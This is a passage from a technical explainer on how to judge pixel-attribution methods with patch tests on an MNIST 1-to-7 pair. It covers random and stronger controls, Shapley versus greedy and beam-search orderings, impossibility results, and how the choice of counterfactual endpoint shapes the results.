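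### Many shuffles, one pair of images

Belahcen and Mussard plot the random ranking as an average with a band from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the 200 shuffles. The band shows how much individual shuffles differ, not the margin of error for the average, which is much smaller. A probability can't have a standard deviation above about 0.5, so the standard error of an average over 200 shuffles is at most about 0.035.

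The band can be very wide even when the average is known precisely. If the classifier needs all four pixels, each shuffle's curve jumps from 0 to 1 at a single edit. The band would then stay at 0 until about *K* = 62, span the full range from 0 to 1 until about *K* = 106, and stay at 1 after that.

To ask whether a ranking could have done so well by luck, the tester can count the shuffles that match it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper about false discoveries in research on neural networks, gives the standard formula for *R* random controls:

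$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that score at least as well}}{R+1}.$$

If none of 200 shuffles does as well as the ranking, the p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. That is good evidence that the ranking didn't do well by luck on this classifier and this pair of images. Ten thousand more shuffles would make the p-value smaller, but they wouldn't show how the ranking does on images of a different 1 and 7.

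That takes more images, and the question becomes how consistently a test orders the methods from one image to the next. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed a measure from psychological testing, Krippendorff's α, which researchers normally use to see whether different raters agree. They treated each image as a rater that puts the attribution methods in order:

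$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement between images}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}.$$

A value of 1 means the order is the same for every image, and 0 means the order is random. Tomsett and colleagues applied this measure to four attribution methods and an edge detector on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They concluded that common perturbation tests can be unreliable on individual images, so a comparison between methods on one image may not hold for another.

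This calculation should exclude the random ranking. If four attribution methods swap places at random from image to image but always beat random order, α for those four is 0. Adding the random ranking as a fifth method that always comes last raises α to about 0.5 over many images, although the test still doesn't distinguish the four real methods.

### Why scattered pixels make a weak opponent

A random order scatters the edits instead of forming the strokes of a handwritten 7. If the bar of the 7 accounts for 15 of the 109 changed pixels, ten random edits will put an average of 1.4 pixels on it, and the result is a 1 with some specks around it. An order that copies neighbouring pixels together is much more likely to produce part of the bar, even if it uses no information about the classifier.

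In deletion tests, scattered pixels are a much stronger baseline. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) describes an experiment in which masking random pixels at first lowered the classifier's score faster than masking the pixels that some attribution methods ranked highest. The methods that did best, such as plain gradients, also tended to pick isolated pixels.

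To separate the effect of the region chosen from the effect of scattering the masked pixels, the researchers masked a random selection of the top pixels in GradCAM's compact maps (in one illustration, 9,000 of the top 12,000). This did better than masking pixels in GradCAM's own order or in a fully random one. Isolated specks seem to disrupt a classifier in their own right, which is enough for a deletion test, but a patch test requires the classifier's answer to change to a particular new digit.

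Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this disruption can be. When they replaced 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs at random, a network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so the damaged photographs still contained much of the information needed to classify them. With retraining, three common attribution methods, including integrated gradients, were no better than random at finding the informative pixels.

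How hard it is to beat a random ranking depends on the test, and it is probably easy for digits made of strokes.

### Stronger controls

The layout of the selected pixels can carry a lot of information by itself. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a network to recognise CIFAR-10 classes from masks that showed which pixels an attribution method had selected but not their values. Its accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network given the full images. Shuffling the pixels destroys this layout and everything else in the ranking. A better control removes the ranking's connection to what the classifier learned but keeps some of its other properties.

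| Control | What it keeps | What a win over it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Contiguous blocks in shuffled order | Neighbouring pixels go in together | The ranking does more than draw connected marks |
| The ranking's own heatmap, shifted at random | The size and shape of the highlighted areas | The location of those areas matters |
| Edges first, or centre first | A simple visual rule | The ranking does more than trace outlines or favour the middle |
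| Magnitude ranking | The size of each pixel's change | The ranking adds something to the plain difference between the images |
| Attributions from an untrained network | The attribution method and the network's architecture | The ranking reflects what the network learned |

Some of these controls are common in other tests. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) compares sixteen attribution methods with maps that ignore the model, including two edge detectors and uniform random noise. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) uses dummy maps to check the tests themselves. With one network, two tests that alter pixels in order of importance ranked the random map well, which casts doubt on those tests.

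In a patch test, only the changed pixels have scores, so shifting the heatmap a long way moves most of the scores onto pixels that are the same in both images. The changed pixels left without a score then tie, and their order becomes random again. The tester can avoid this by using small shifts or by discarding any shift that leaves too many changed pixels unscored.

The simple rules that a ranking is compared with should also suit the pair of images. For turning a 1 into a 7, copying pixels from the centre outwards is a poor rule, but copying from top to bottom could do well, for the same reason that row-major tie-breaking would. If a ranking beats the centre-outwards rule but not the top-to-bottom one, that probably does not show much.

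The MNIST experiment includes only one of these controls, the magnitude ranking. It beats random order by 0.47 in AUC, while the micro-game ranking beats random by 0.78. A method that never uses the classifier can therefore account for about 60% of the micro-game ranking's lead. The remaining 0.31 is better evidence that the classifier's responses help, although comparisons with the other controls (blocks, shifted maps or a top-to-bottom order) might reduce it further.

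### Rankings from an untrained network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 brain-scanning study in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people, and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond. The corresponding check for a neural network is to randomize its weights, rerun the analysis used to explain it, and see whether that still produces an explanation.

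In an experiment in the paper, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using only the internal activity of BERT, a language model. The classifier did far better than guessing at every layer, but not significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Some of the information was already in the words, and the random layers preserved it.

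Other results passed this comparison. For example, the final layers of another trained language model predicted the locations of places clearly better than copies with randomised layers did, so the control can detect learning.

For a patch test, the tester would order the pixels by running the attribution method on untrained copies of the network. The trained classifier should still score the hybrid images, because a bar would hardly change an untrained network's probability for 7.

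This control is useful because an untrained copy could beat random order without having learned anything about digits. For example, integrated gradients scores scale with each pixel's total change, so even with meaningless gradients, the pixels that change most tend to get the largest scores, positive or negative. With 20 untrained copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. This comparison takes little compute for integrated gradients, but the micro-game ranking would need more than four million runs of the network.

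### Distance from random as a score for the test

*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) uses the random ranking to compare several perturbation tests themselves, by how far each one separates real attribution methods from random maps. The paper's own test resembles a patch test, but an image generator supplies the new pixels.

1. Take a photograph and find the classifier's runner-up, the class with the second-highest score.
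2. Divide the attribution map into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and select the top 10%, then 20%, and so on up to 50%.
3. Ask Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, to repaint the selected patches with the name of the runner-up class as its prompt.
4. Give a score of zero unless the classifier's answer changes to the runner-up. If it does, run the attribution method again on the new image. The score is the share of the most relevant pixels for the runner-up that lie in the repainted area or were already among the most relevant for that class.

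Requiring the classifier's answer to change to a particular class excludes accidental changes, such as when the classifier labels a half-erased animal a jigsaw puzzle. The generator must also be able to draw that class, so the researchers kept a class only if the classifier recognised at least half of 20 generated examples. This left 661 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes for two of their networks.

The area under each method's curve was calculated, and the areas from each test were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The larger the distance between the attribution methods' average area and the random map's area, the better the test separates the methods from the random map.

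| Test | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet (cats and dogs) | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting pixels | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Blurring pixels | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Replacing with the average colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Inpainting the runner-up | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

On the first three networks, inpainting best separated the methods from a random ranking, though its lead over blurring on ResNet-50 was only 0.06. Blurring was slightly ahead on the vision transformer.

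The rescaling makes these distances hard to compare. If the random map scores 0.10 and two attribution methods score 0.11 and 0.12, the distance is the same as if the three scores were 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90. The formula also takes an absolute value, so a test that rated random maps far better than real ones would get a high score.

The random map may again be a weak baseline. Cohen and colleagues note that they use patches because Stable Diffusion has difficulty repainting distant single pixels. Random patches are still scattered, which makes it hard to paint a convincing animal into them. Part of the distance may therefore arise because the generator works better on compact areas.

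The same doubt applies to SmoothGrad, an attribution method with scattered maps. The older tests ranked it first on the convolutional networks, but the inpainting test ranked methods with more compact maps higher. The researchers suspect that scattered edits confused the classifier in the older tests. The generator's difficulty with scattered patches could also explain the change. Comparing each real map with random maps that have the same clumping would help decide between these explanations.

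Cohen and colleagues also asked people to choose between maps in cases where their test and an older one disagreed about the best attribution, using ten images for each of the three older tests. The 22 participants gave 656 responses and strongly preferred the maps that the inpainting test had ranked first. They agreed closely with each other, with an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement. But they judged which map looked right for the image and the label, without seeing what the classifier used. The study also used few images, and more responses to the same images don't make up for that.

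### Matched controls in tests of language models

Researchers who edit text also have to choose a fair control. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) studied counterfactual prompts, which change one fact in a question to test whether a language model's answer changes. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical questions changed 14.9% of the model's answers, but rewording a sentence without changing its meaning changed 14.1%, so the first figure on its own is not good evidence of gender bias.

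The amount of text changed also matters. On one type of medical decision, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as paraphrases went from altering 5% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) to altering 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore aimed to keep the share of tokens changed by each paraphrase within half a percentage point of the share changed by the targeted edit.

They then repeated part of an earlier study that had found that language models were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Compared with matched paraphrases, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. All five involved adding colourful language and were on the smaller of two models.

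In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the output significantly more than rerunning the same prompt did. Twelve of those 14 effects were no longer significant when compared with paraphrases, the stronger control. The random ranking in a patch test may be a similarly weak control to rerunning the prompt.

A strict control could also hide real effects, so Yang and colleagues checked for that. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers, and the method detected this easily. It also found a genuine bias in a task about occupations, where changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" relative to "nurse" by about half a unit, though this rarely changed the answer. A null result against paraphrases is weaker evidence than a positive one, because some paraphrases may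 alter the meaning and make the control too strict.

The patch test compares all rankings at the same number of edits, *K*. It could also match them on how much the pixels change and how closely they cluster. For the micro-game ranking's first six pixels, the tester could draw a few thousand other sets of six changed pixels with similar clustering and a similar total change in brightness. The share of those sets that raise the probability of 7 to 0.9 would show how unusual the ranking's choice was.

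## Does the steepest curve identify the best attribution?

The steepest curve doesn't always identify the best attribution. A steep budget curve shows that a ranking puts effective edits early. Many attribution methods aim instead to divide the credit for the whole change fairly among the pixels, and a fair division doesn't always give the shortest sequence of edits.

*The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) traces the difference to the Shapley value's origin as a rule for fair sharing. Other methods look for a minimal sufficient subset, a set of features that is enough for the prediction and includes none that are unnecessary. The paper argues that both can be correct explanations of the same prediction, even for a trivial model.

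### A fair score that costs an extra edit

Suppose that only three pixels, *a*, *b* and *c*, differ between the two images. Copying either *a* or *b* raises the probability of 7 from 0 to 0.60, and copying the other one as well adds nothing, perhaps because they are neighbours in the bar of the 7 and either one closes a gap. Copying *c* adds 0.35 whether or not the others have been copied.

In half of all orders *a* comes before *b* and adds 0.60, and in the other half it adds nothing, so its Shapley value is 0.30. The same goes for *b*, and *c* gets 0.35. The Shapley ranking therefore starts with *c*.

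| Order | Probability after 1, 2 and 3 edits | K@0.5 | K@0.9 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c*, *a*, *b* (Shapley) | 0.35, 0.95, 0.95 | 2 | 2 | 0.592 |
| *a*, *b*, *c* (Equal Surplus) | 0.60, 0.60, 0.95 | 1 | 3 | 0.558 |
| *a*, *c*, *b* (best possible) | 0.60, 0.95, 0.95 | 1 | 2 | 0.675 |

The Shapley order needs two edits to pass one half, although one is enough. Equal Surplus, which scores each pixel by the effect it has alone, passes one half with its first edit but then wastes an edit on *b*. The order *a*, *c*, *b* is the best editing plan, but it would be a strange ranking of importance because it puts two interchangeable pixels at opposite ends of the list.

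Hama and colleagues prove the general point with a three-feature example in which two features again have less effect together than separately. They also show that the conflict can't arise with only two features. They conclude that neither measure is wrong and that each can roughly substitute for the other.

The Shapley order gives the highest possible AUC when each feature has its own separate effect and the model adds the effects up. This holds even if the model then passes the sum through an increasing function, as logistic regression does. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* suggests that because such simple models often predict well, more complicated ones will often make similar predictions, and AUC should then be a useful way to compare attributions.

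That expectation has not been proven for image classifiers, whose pixels can interact strongly. On the MNIST pair, though, Equal Surplus came within one edit of the Shapley rankings at both thresholds, so the conflict may have been mild there.

### No single order is best at every budget

With a different classifier, copying pixel *c* alone gives a probability of 0.40, and copying *a* or *b* alone gives 0. Copying *a* and *b* together gives 0.90, copying *c* with either of them still gives 0.40, and copying all three gives 1.

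The best single edit is *c*, and the best pair is *a* and *b*. No single ranking can produce both, because each edit stays in place when the next one is made. A tester who starts with *c* can't reach 0.90 with the second edit.

| Order | Probability after 1, 2 and 3 edits | K@0.4 | K@0.5 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c*, *a*, *b* | 0.40, 0.40, 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.433 |
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 0, 0.90, 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.467 |

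The better order therefore depends on how many edits the user can make. The Shapley values are 0.35 each for *a* and *b* and 0.30 for *c*, so the Shapley ranking has the higher AUC here, although its first edit has no effect.

A normalised score should compare a method with the best ranking, as Edin and colleagues did, and not with the best set at each budget. In this example, a curve through the best sets would have an AUC of 0.60, but no ranking can produce that curve.

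### Is the comparison circular?

Shapley rankings have an advantage in this test because Belahcen and Mussard used hybrids of the same 1 and 7 both to compute the Shapley scores and to test the resulting rankings. An ordinary gradient heatmap, by contrast, is computed from tiny changes to a single image.

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) objects to perturbation tests in general. Such a test assigns importance to groups of features by changing them and watching the output, so it is itself an attribution method. For instance, a deletion test that stops after one word is leave-one-out, an old method that scores each word by the effect of removing it alone. Comparing another method with the test therefore shows how similar the two are, not whether the other method is faithful to the model.

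The patch test has the same property at *K* = 1. The best first edit copies the pixel that raises the probability most when copied alone. Equal Surplus always starts with that pixel, so no other method can beat it at that budget, whatever the classifier has learned. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) prove the equivalent for text, where leave-one-out gets the best possible score both on a test that removes only the top-ranked word and on one that correlates a method's scores with the effects of removing single words.

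At larger budgets, the overlap is smaller than it seems. About two billion different sets of six pixels can be drawn from 109, and 200 sampled orders include at most 200 of them, so the Shapley estimates were very unlikely to include the exact hybrid at which the probability passed 0.9. A given pixel is also among the first six in only about 11 of the 200 orders. Most of its score comes from hybrids with dozens of copied pixels, but hybrids with only a handful decided the test, so the scores had to generalise from one kind to the other to do well.

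A more direct reply is that if a method is meant to attribute the change from this 1 to this 7, its scores should predict what happens when someone makes part of that change. If editing the top-ranked pixels barely affects the classifier's output, it is reasonable to ask what the scores are for. This seems right for any method that takes both images as input, including integrated gradients with the 1 as its reference. It doesn't apply to an ordinary heatmap of the 7, which isn't meant to describe a change from a 1.

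The reply supports using the test to measure how well scores predict these edits, but it can't show that an explanation ought to predict them. Zhou and Shah point out that anyone can design a test on which a favourite method comes first, for example by scoring every explanation by its distance from that method's output. They would prefer to judge explanations by how much they help with a practical task.

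### Searching for the best order directly

If the aim is to flip the answer with as few edits as possible, a tester can search for the best order of edits instead of deriving it from a theory of how to assign credit to features. Zhou and Shah ask why researchers who treat the test score as a measure of quality so rarely do this. They ran a beam search on a classifier that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Their score was the average drop in the output as the most important words were deleted, minus the average shortfall as those words were added to an empty text.

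| Method | Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.720 |
| LIME (fits a simple linear model near the input) | 0.649 |
| SHAP (estimates Shapley values) | 0.578 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.481 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.469 |
| Gradient | 0.218 |
| Random | 0.006 |

Searching for the explanation with the highest score risks Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. The search might have found words that fool the classifier but play no part in its normal behaviour. Zhou and Shah looked for this and found no strong evidence of it. The explanations found by the search also did well on average on other perturbation tests, and were competitive on tests where the researchers knew which words mattered.

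But their sentences averaged 19 words. In an image with 109 changed pixels, a search has far more ways to find a few specks that change the classifier's answer without resembling any part of a 7, so the tester should look at the hybrids as well as the curve.

The simplest search is greedy, like Goyal and colleagues' search for region swaps, and tries every remaining pixel at each step. Ordering all 109 pixels takes 109 + 108 + … + 1 = 5,995 runs of the classifier, and the first six take only 639. The Shapley rankings in the MNIST experiment took about 22,000 and 218,000 runs, so a greedy ranking would have required fewer runs than either. It would also have shown how much room for improvement was left. If greedy search had passed one half after two edits, the four edits needed by the micro-game ranking would look less impressive.

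Greedy search gives only an approximate ceiling. In the example where *a* and *b* work as a pair, it takes *c* first and needs three edits to pass one half, while the Shapley ranking needs two. Beam search with a beam width of two avoids this mistake. It keeps both *c* and *a* after the first step, then finds that *a* followed by *b* has the larger running total (0.90 against 0.80), and ends with the better order.

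### When greedy search has a guarantee

Greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible value at any budget if the function is submodular and never falls as features are added. Submodular means that adding a feature never helps more when other features are already in place. The classifier with the interchangeable pixels is submodular, but the one with the pair is not, because *b* adds nothing alone and 0.90 after *a*. On that classifier, greedy search reaches 0.40 at two edits, which is 44% of the possible 0.90.

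Several methods for photographs use greedy search to order regions, and their developers have often justified it by analogy with submodular functions. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, show that the justification fails for the score that these methods usually optimise. If *G*(*X*) is the classifier's output when only the regions in *X* are visible, and *U* is the set of all regions, that score is

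$$F(X) = G(X) + G(U) - G(U \setminus X).$$

It rewards a set that restores the answer when shown and destroys it when hidden. A short calculation shows why it can't be submodular. Adding region *e* to *X* changes *F* by

$$\big[G(X \cup e) - G(X)\big] + \big[G(U \setminus X) - G(U \setminus (X \cup e))\big].$$

Replacing *X* with the set of all regions outside *X* ∪ *e* swaps the two brackets and leaves the total unchanged. So *e* adds the same amount whether it goes in first or last. If its contribution also can't grow as more regions are added, it must be constant, and *F* is a sum of separate effects. An earlier paper on the same algorithm, *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (2025), treated the score as approximately submodular. The 2026 paper drops that assumption and proves weaker guarantees under different ones.

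Those assumptions may not hold for a given classifier, so the measured results matter more. PhaseWin is a faster version of greedy search. It scans all remaining regions once, accepts the best, and uses that region's gain to decide which others to recheck soon, which to leave for later and which to discard. It then rechecks only the first group before the next full scan. Gu, Zhang and colleagues tested it on 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs per network, dividing each photograph into about 50 regions.

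| Ranking | Insertion AUC, CLIP vision transformer | Runs per image | Insertion AUC, ResNet-101 | Runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.824 | 1,736 | 0.793 | 1,744 |
| PhaseWin | 0.799 | 872 | 0.767 | 908 |
| RISE (random masks) | 0.636 | 5,000 | 0.608 | 5,000 |
| Gradient | 0.440 | – | 0.465 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.421 | – | 0.506 | – |

PhaseWin kept about 97% of greedy search's score with about half the runs. Both scored much higher than the gradient methods, but that lead needs the same caution as the Shapley rankings' lead in a patch test, because the searches optimise the classifier's response to masked photographs, which is also what the insertion test measures. The gap does show that some insertion orders restore the answer much sooner than the order a gradient map gives.

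*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang et al., 2026) addresses the weakness shown by the pair example. Its method, TRACE, searches for the best set of exactly *k* regions without building it up one region at a time. It draws many random sets of that size, runs the classifier on each, and makes the regions in the best-scoring sets more likely to appear in the next round. With *k* = 2, it would find *a* and *b* as soon as it drew them together. When the user needs a full ranking, TRACE orders the regions within its best set, keeps as many as it takes to reach 80% of that set's score, and ranks the rest by greedy search.

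On correctly classified photographs divided into 64 regions, starting greedy search from TRACE raised the insertion AUC from 0.843 to 0.868 on the CLIP transformer and from 0.841 to 0.848 on ResNet-101. It also took slightly fewer runs in total. Greedy search alone had therefore not reached the highest possible score, though the improvement on ResNet-101 was small. The deletion score got worse on ResNet-101, from 0.130 to 0.142 (lower is better), so an order that restores the answer sooner can take longer to destroy it. TRACE also requires the user to choose *k* in advance, and its results vary a little each time because it samples at random.

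Greedy search and a small beam search are probably enough as references for a patch test on digits. A beam search that keeps five partial orders needs about five times as many runs as greedy search, which is manageable for one pair of images.

### The smallest set of pixels that is enough

A user with a fixed target may not need to rank the pixels. For example, someone who wants to know which pixels to edit to bring the probability of 7 to one half needs only a set that does so, preferably the smallest.

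Any ranking's K@τ gives an upper limit on the size of that set. On the MNIST pair, the micro-game ranking passed 0.5 with four pixels, so the smallest set has four pixels or fewer. Trying every set of one, two or three pixels would show whether four is the minimum. This would take 215,929 runs, slightly fewer than computing the micro-game scores took. For a target of 0.9, the best rankings took six edits, so the same check would have to cover sets of up to five pixels, which would take about 123 million runs.

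Exhaustive checks are infeasible for photographs. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) looked for small sets of pixels that keep a photograph's original label when a fixed value replaces all the other pixels. Their tool masks different combinations of image areas, divides the areas that matter into smaller ones, and maps how responsible each pixel is for the label. It then adds pixels in order of responsibility, as in an insertion test, and stops when the label returns. The size of the set therefore depends on the quality of the ranking, and a smaller set may exist.

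They ran this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and 15 networks. On average, the sets covered 5% of the image for one ConvNext network and 25% for one Inception network. All 15 networks had larger sets for photographs they misclassified. The tool and settings were the same throughout, so these differences probably reflect how the networks use images more than how good the rankings were. The sets could also differ in location. On one photograph of a seashell, a ResNet's set did not overlap with another network's.

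Several sets of pixels can also each be sufficient for the same network and image. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives an example from text, in which "tastes" and "good" are enough for a positive verdict on a product, and so are "tastes" and "refreshing". A method that returns only one set, or never uses the same word twice, would miss the alternative. The thesis also warns that some sets only appear sufficient because of how the features were removed.

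A budget curve can't show such alternatives. In the example with interchangeable pixels, *a* and *b* each pass one half alone. The orders *a*, *c*, *b* and *b*, *c*, *a* have identical curves, and neither curve shows that the last pixel could have replaced the first. Listing both one-pixel sets would show that.

### What the scores alone can't tell

The interchangeable pixels have Shapley values of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.35. A classifier that adds 0.30, 0.30 and 0.35 for the three pixels has the same values. For that classifier, the best order starts with *c*, and no single edit passes one half. Two classifiers can therefore have the same Shapley values but different best first edits, and the values alone cannot distinguish them.

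*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much broader result of this kind for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the reference inputs. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

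The theorem concerns questions about small changes, such as whether the output rises or falls when one feature increases slightly. Suppose a model has one feature, with a current value of 1 and a reference value of 0. In one version of the model, the output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1. In another, the output climbs from 0 to 1.1 as the feature reaches 0.9, then falls, passing through 1 at the feature's current value. A complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both cases, although a small increase in the feature raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

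To measure success, Bilodeau and colleagues use two rates for a rule that picks between two candidate behaviours. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers when one behaviour is the true one, and specificity is the share when the other is. They take the worst case over all models with each behaviour, and prove that any rule based only on the scores satisfies

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1,$$

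which a coin flip already achieves. The proof needs two conditions:

- The reference must include values of the feature outside the small range that the question is about.
- The family of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

The theorem covers only the worst case, and attributions might do better on trained networks. To find out, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including MNIST, and tested whether the scores predicted the effect of moving a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

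The theorem doesn't apply directly to a patch test. The test moves a pixel all the way from its value in the 1 to its value in the 7, so when the 1 is the reference, the reference lies within that range and the theorem's first condition fails. In the one-feature example, the score of 1 is exactly the effect of the full move, whatever happens in between. With several pixels, interactions between them break the link between scores and edits, as in the two classifiers with identical Shapley values.

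Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then running the model as many times as the task requires. In one of their calculations, about 20,000 runs are enough to tell whether a model responds to ten pixels of a watermark, with no false alarms and more than 90% of real responses detected. This advice carries over well to patch tests. If the task is to find a few pixels that turn a 1 into a 7, it leads to greedy or beam search.

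### Other objections to Shapley rankings

A Shapley value of zero doesn't mean that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule made no difference. Suppose that copying pixel *d* first raises the probability by 0.30, and copying it after pixel *e* lowers the probability by 0.30. Its average effect is zero, so a Shapley ranking would place it below any pixel with a small positive score, even though it could be the best first edit. To reveal such cases, the tester could use the orders already sampled to report the spread of each pixel's effects along with the average.

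Hama and colleagues discuss a dilemma that Kumar and colleagues raised in 2020. A method that can give credit to a feature the model never uses produces results that are hard to interpret, but a method that can't may hide something people care about, such as a lending model's reliance on features associated with an applicant's race when it never sees race itself. Hama and colleagues accept that such criticisms have force but think the methods are still worth having, because people use opaque models widely and need some way to find their flaws. The patch test is a method of the second kind, because a pixel that the classifier ignores can't change the output for any hybrid and so has a Shapley value of zero.

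Correlated features cause a further problem for rankings meant to hold beyond one trained network. Two neighbouring pixels in the bar of a 7 carry almost the same information, so one network may learn to rely on the left pixel and another, equally accurate, on the right. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that in such cases no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. A ranking must lack at least one of these properties. For example, declaring the two pixels tied gives up completeness.

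A patch test on a fixed classifier doesn't require stability, so it avoids this conflict. But its best ranking may not be the best for the same network retrained from a different random start. To say which pixels matter to MNIST classifiers in general, a tester would have to repeat the test on several retrained networks and allow ties between pixels whose order keeps changing.

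## How much do the endpoint and the half-patched images shape the result?

The choice of endpoint can change the result a great deal, because it determines which pixels the tester may copy and what values they take. The half-patched images can also affect the result, because a picture that is mostly a 1 with a few pixels of a 7 is unlike anything in the training data. If the classifier's answer changes on such a picture, that may reflect how it reacts to strange images more than how it recognises a 7.

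### Where the 7 comes from

A tester can pick any real 7, find the real 7 most like the 1, use a generator to edit the 1 into a 7, or optimise the 1's pixels until the classifier labels the image a 7.

| Endpoint | Number of changed pixels | What the changes mean | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random real 7 | Large | Class, handwriting and position, mixed together | Moving a stroke looks like evidence for 7 |
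| Nearest real 7 | Smaller | Mostly class, if a close match exists | The nearest 7 may be an unusual one |
| GAN or diffusion edit of the 1 | Often small, plus faint changes elsewhere | Class, as the generator has learned it | Artefacts |
| Optimised image | Depends on the distance that the optimiser minimises | Whatever moves this classifier | The image may still look like a 1 |

In *GANMEX*, Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021) measured how far such images lie from the original using Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. On MNIST, a random image of the target class was 10.32 away on average, the nearest training image 7.18, and an image from their generator 7.17. Squaring these distances gives a rough idea of the number of edits. The random image differs by the equivalent of about 107 pixels changing fully from black to white, and the other two by about half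 that. The actual number of changed pixels is higher because many pixels at stroke edges change only partly.

The generator's images were no closer than the nearest real ones on MNIST, but they were closer on datasets with more varied images. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the generated images were 3.42 away and the nearest real ones 5.94. On CIFAR-10, the distances were 6.89 and 10.54. House numbers differ in font, colour and background, so the training set often has no close match.

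A generator has to be trained explicitly to leave the rest of the image unchanged. Shih and colleagues coloured the MNIST digits red, green or blue at random, so colour carried no information about the class. Without a penalty on the distance from the original, their generator sometimes changed the colour along with the digit. Using such an image as the endpoint would fill the list of changed pixels with irrelevant edits.

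During training, they also used the classifier under study to check whether each generated image belonged to the target class, so the endpoint depends on that classifier. When they replaced the classifier's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, their generated images changed, while those from a separately trained GAN stayed the same. But giving the classifier's output too much weight in training added noise that made the images unrealistic.

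Optimisation takes this to the extreme. Sevellec and colleagues point out that the closest image with a different answer, with no other condition, is an adversarial example. They therefore define a counterfactual with an extra requirement. If *d* is a distance, *f* the classifier's answer and *q*₇ the probability density of real 7s, the aim is to

$$\text{minimise } d(x', x^0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = 7 \ \text{ and } \ q_7(x') \ge \varepsilon .$$

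The last condition requires *x*′ to be a plausible 7. Without it, a patch test would copy pixels from an image whose only connection with 7s is that the classifier mislabels it as one.

### Strokes that don't line up

Suppose a 1 is a stem two pixels wide and 18 tall, and a 7 is the same stem with a 12-pixel bar to the left of its top. If the stems line up, only the 12 bar pixels change. If the 7 sits three pixels further left, the edit must also erase the old stem's 36 pixels and add 36 for the new one, so 84 pixels change.

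Suppose also that the classifier answers 7 as soon as six bar pixels are in place, wherever the stem is. With the aligned pair, every order takes six edits, because there are only bar pixels to copy. With the misaligned pair, an ideal ranking still takes six, but a random order takes 6 × 85 / 13, or about 39, on average. The magnitude ranking does no better than random, because every pixel on the list changes by the full amount. The ideal ranking's lead over random therefore grows from 0 to about 33 edits, although the classifier is the same.

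A real classifier probably also responds to the stem, which makes the stem's position look like evidence. Erasing part of the old stem weakens the evidence for a 1, so those pixels can get positive scores for 7. But moving the 1 three pixels to the left would also require erasing them. The scores may therefore be correct for this pair of images and still mislead anyone who reads them as the difference between 1s and 7s.

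Shih and colleagues saw the effect in their heatmaps. An ideal endpoint for turning a 0 into a 6 keeps the C-shaped part, erases the top right corner and closes the lower loop. Their generator did roughly that. The nearest real 6s differed from the 0 in more places, and the heatmaps highlighted those places too.

The simplest remedy is to slide the 7 to where it overlaps the 1 most and check that the classifier still labels it a 7. Matching images by learned features instead of raw pixels may also help. Sevellec and colleagues paired their training images that way. When they switched to random pairs on MNIST, their generator's outputs moved about 13% further from the original class, measured by FID.

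A control can show how much position still matters. The tester copies pixels into the first 1 from a second 1 that sits where the 7 does. If copying a stem pixel from the second 1 changes the classifier's probabilities as much as copying the same pixel from the 7, the effect comes from position.

### How small a change counts

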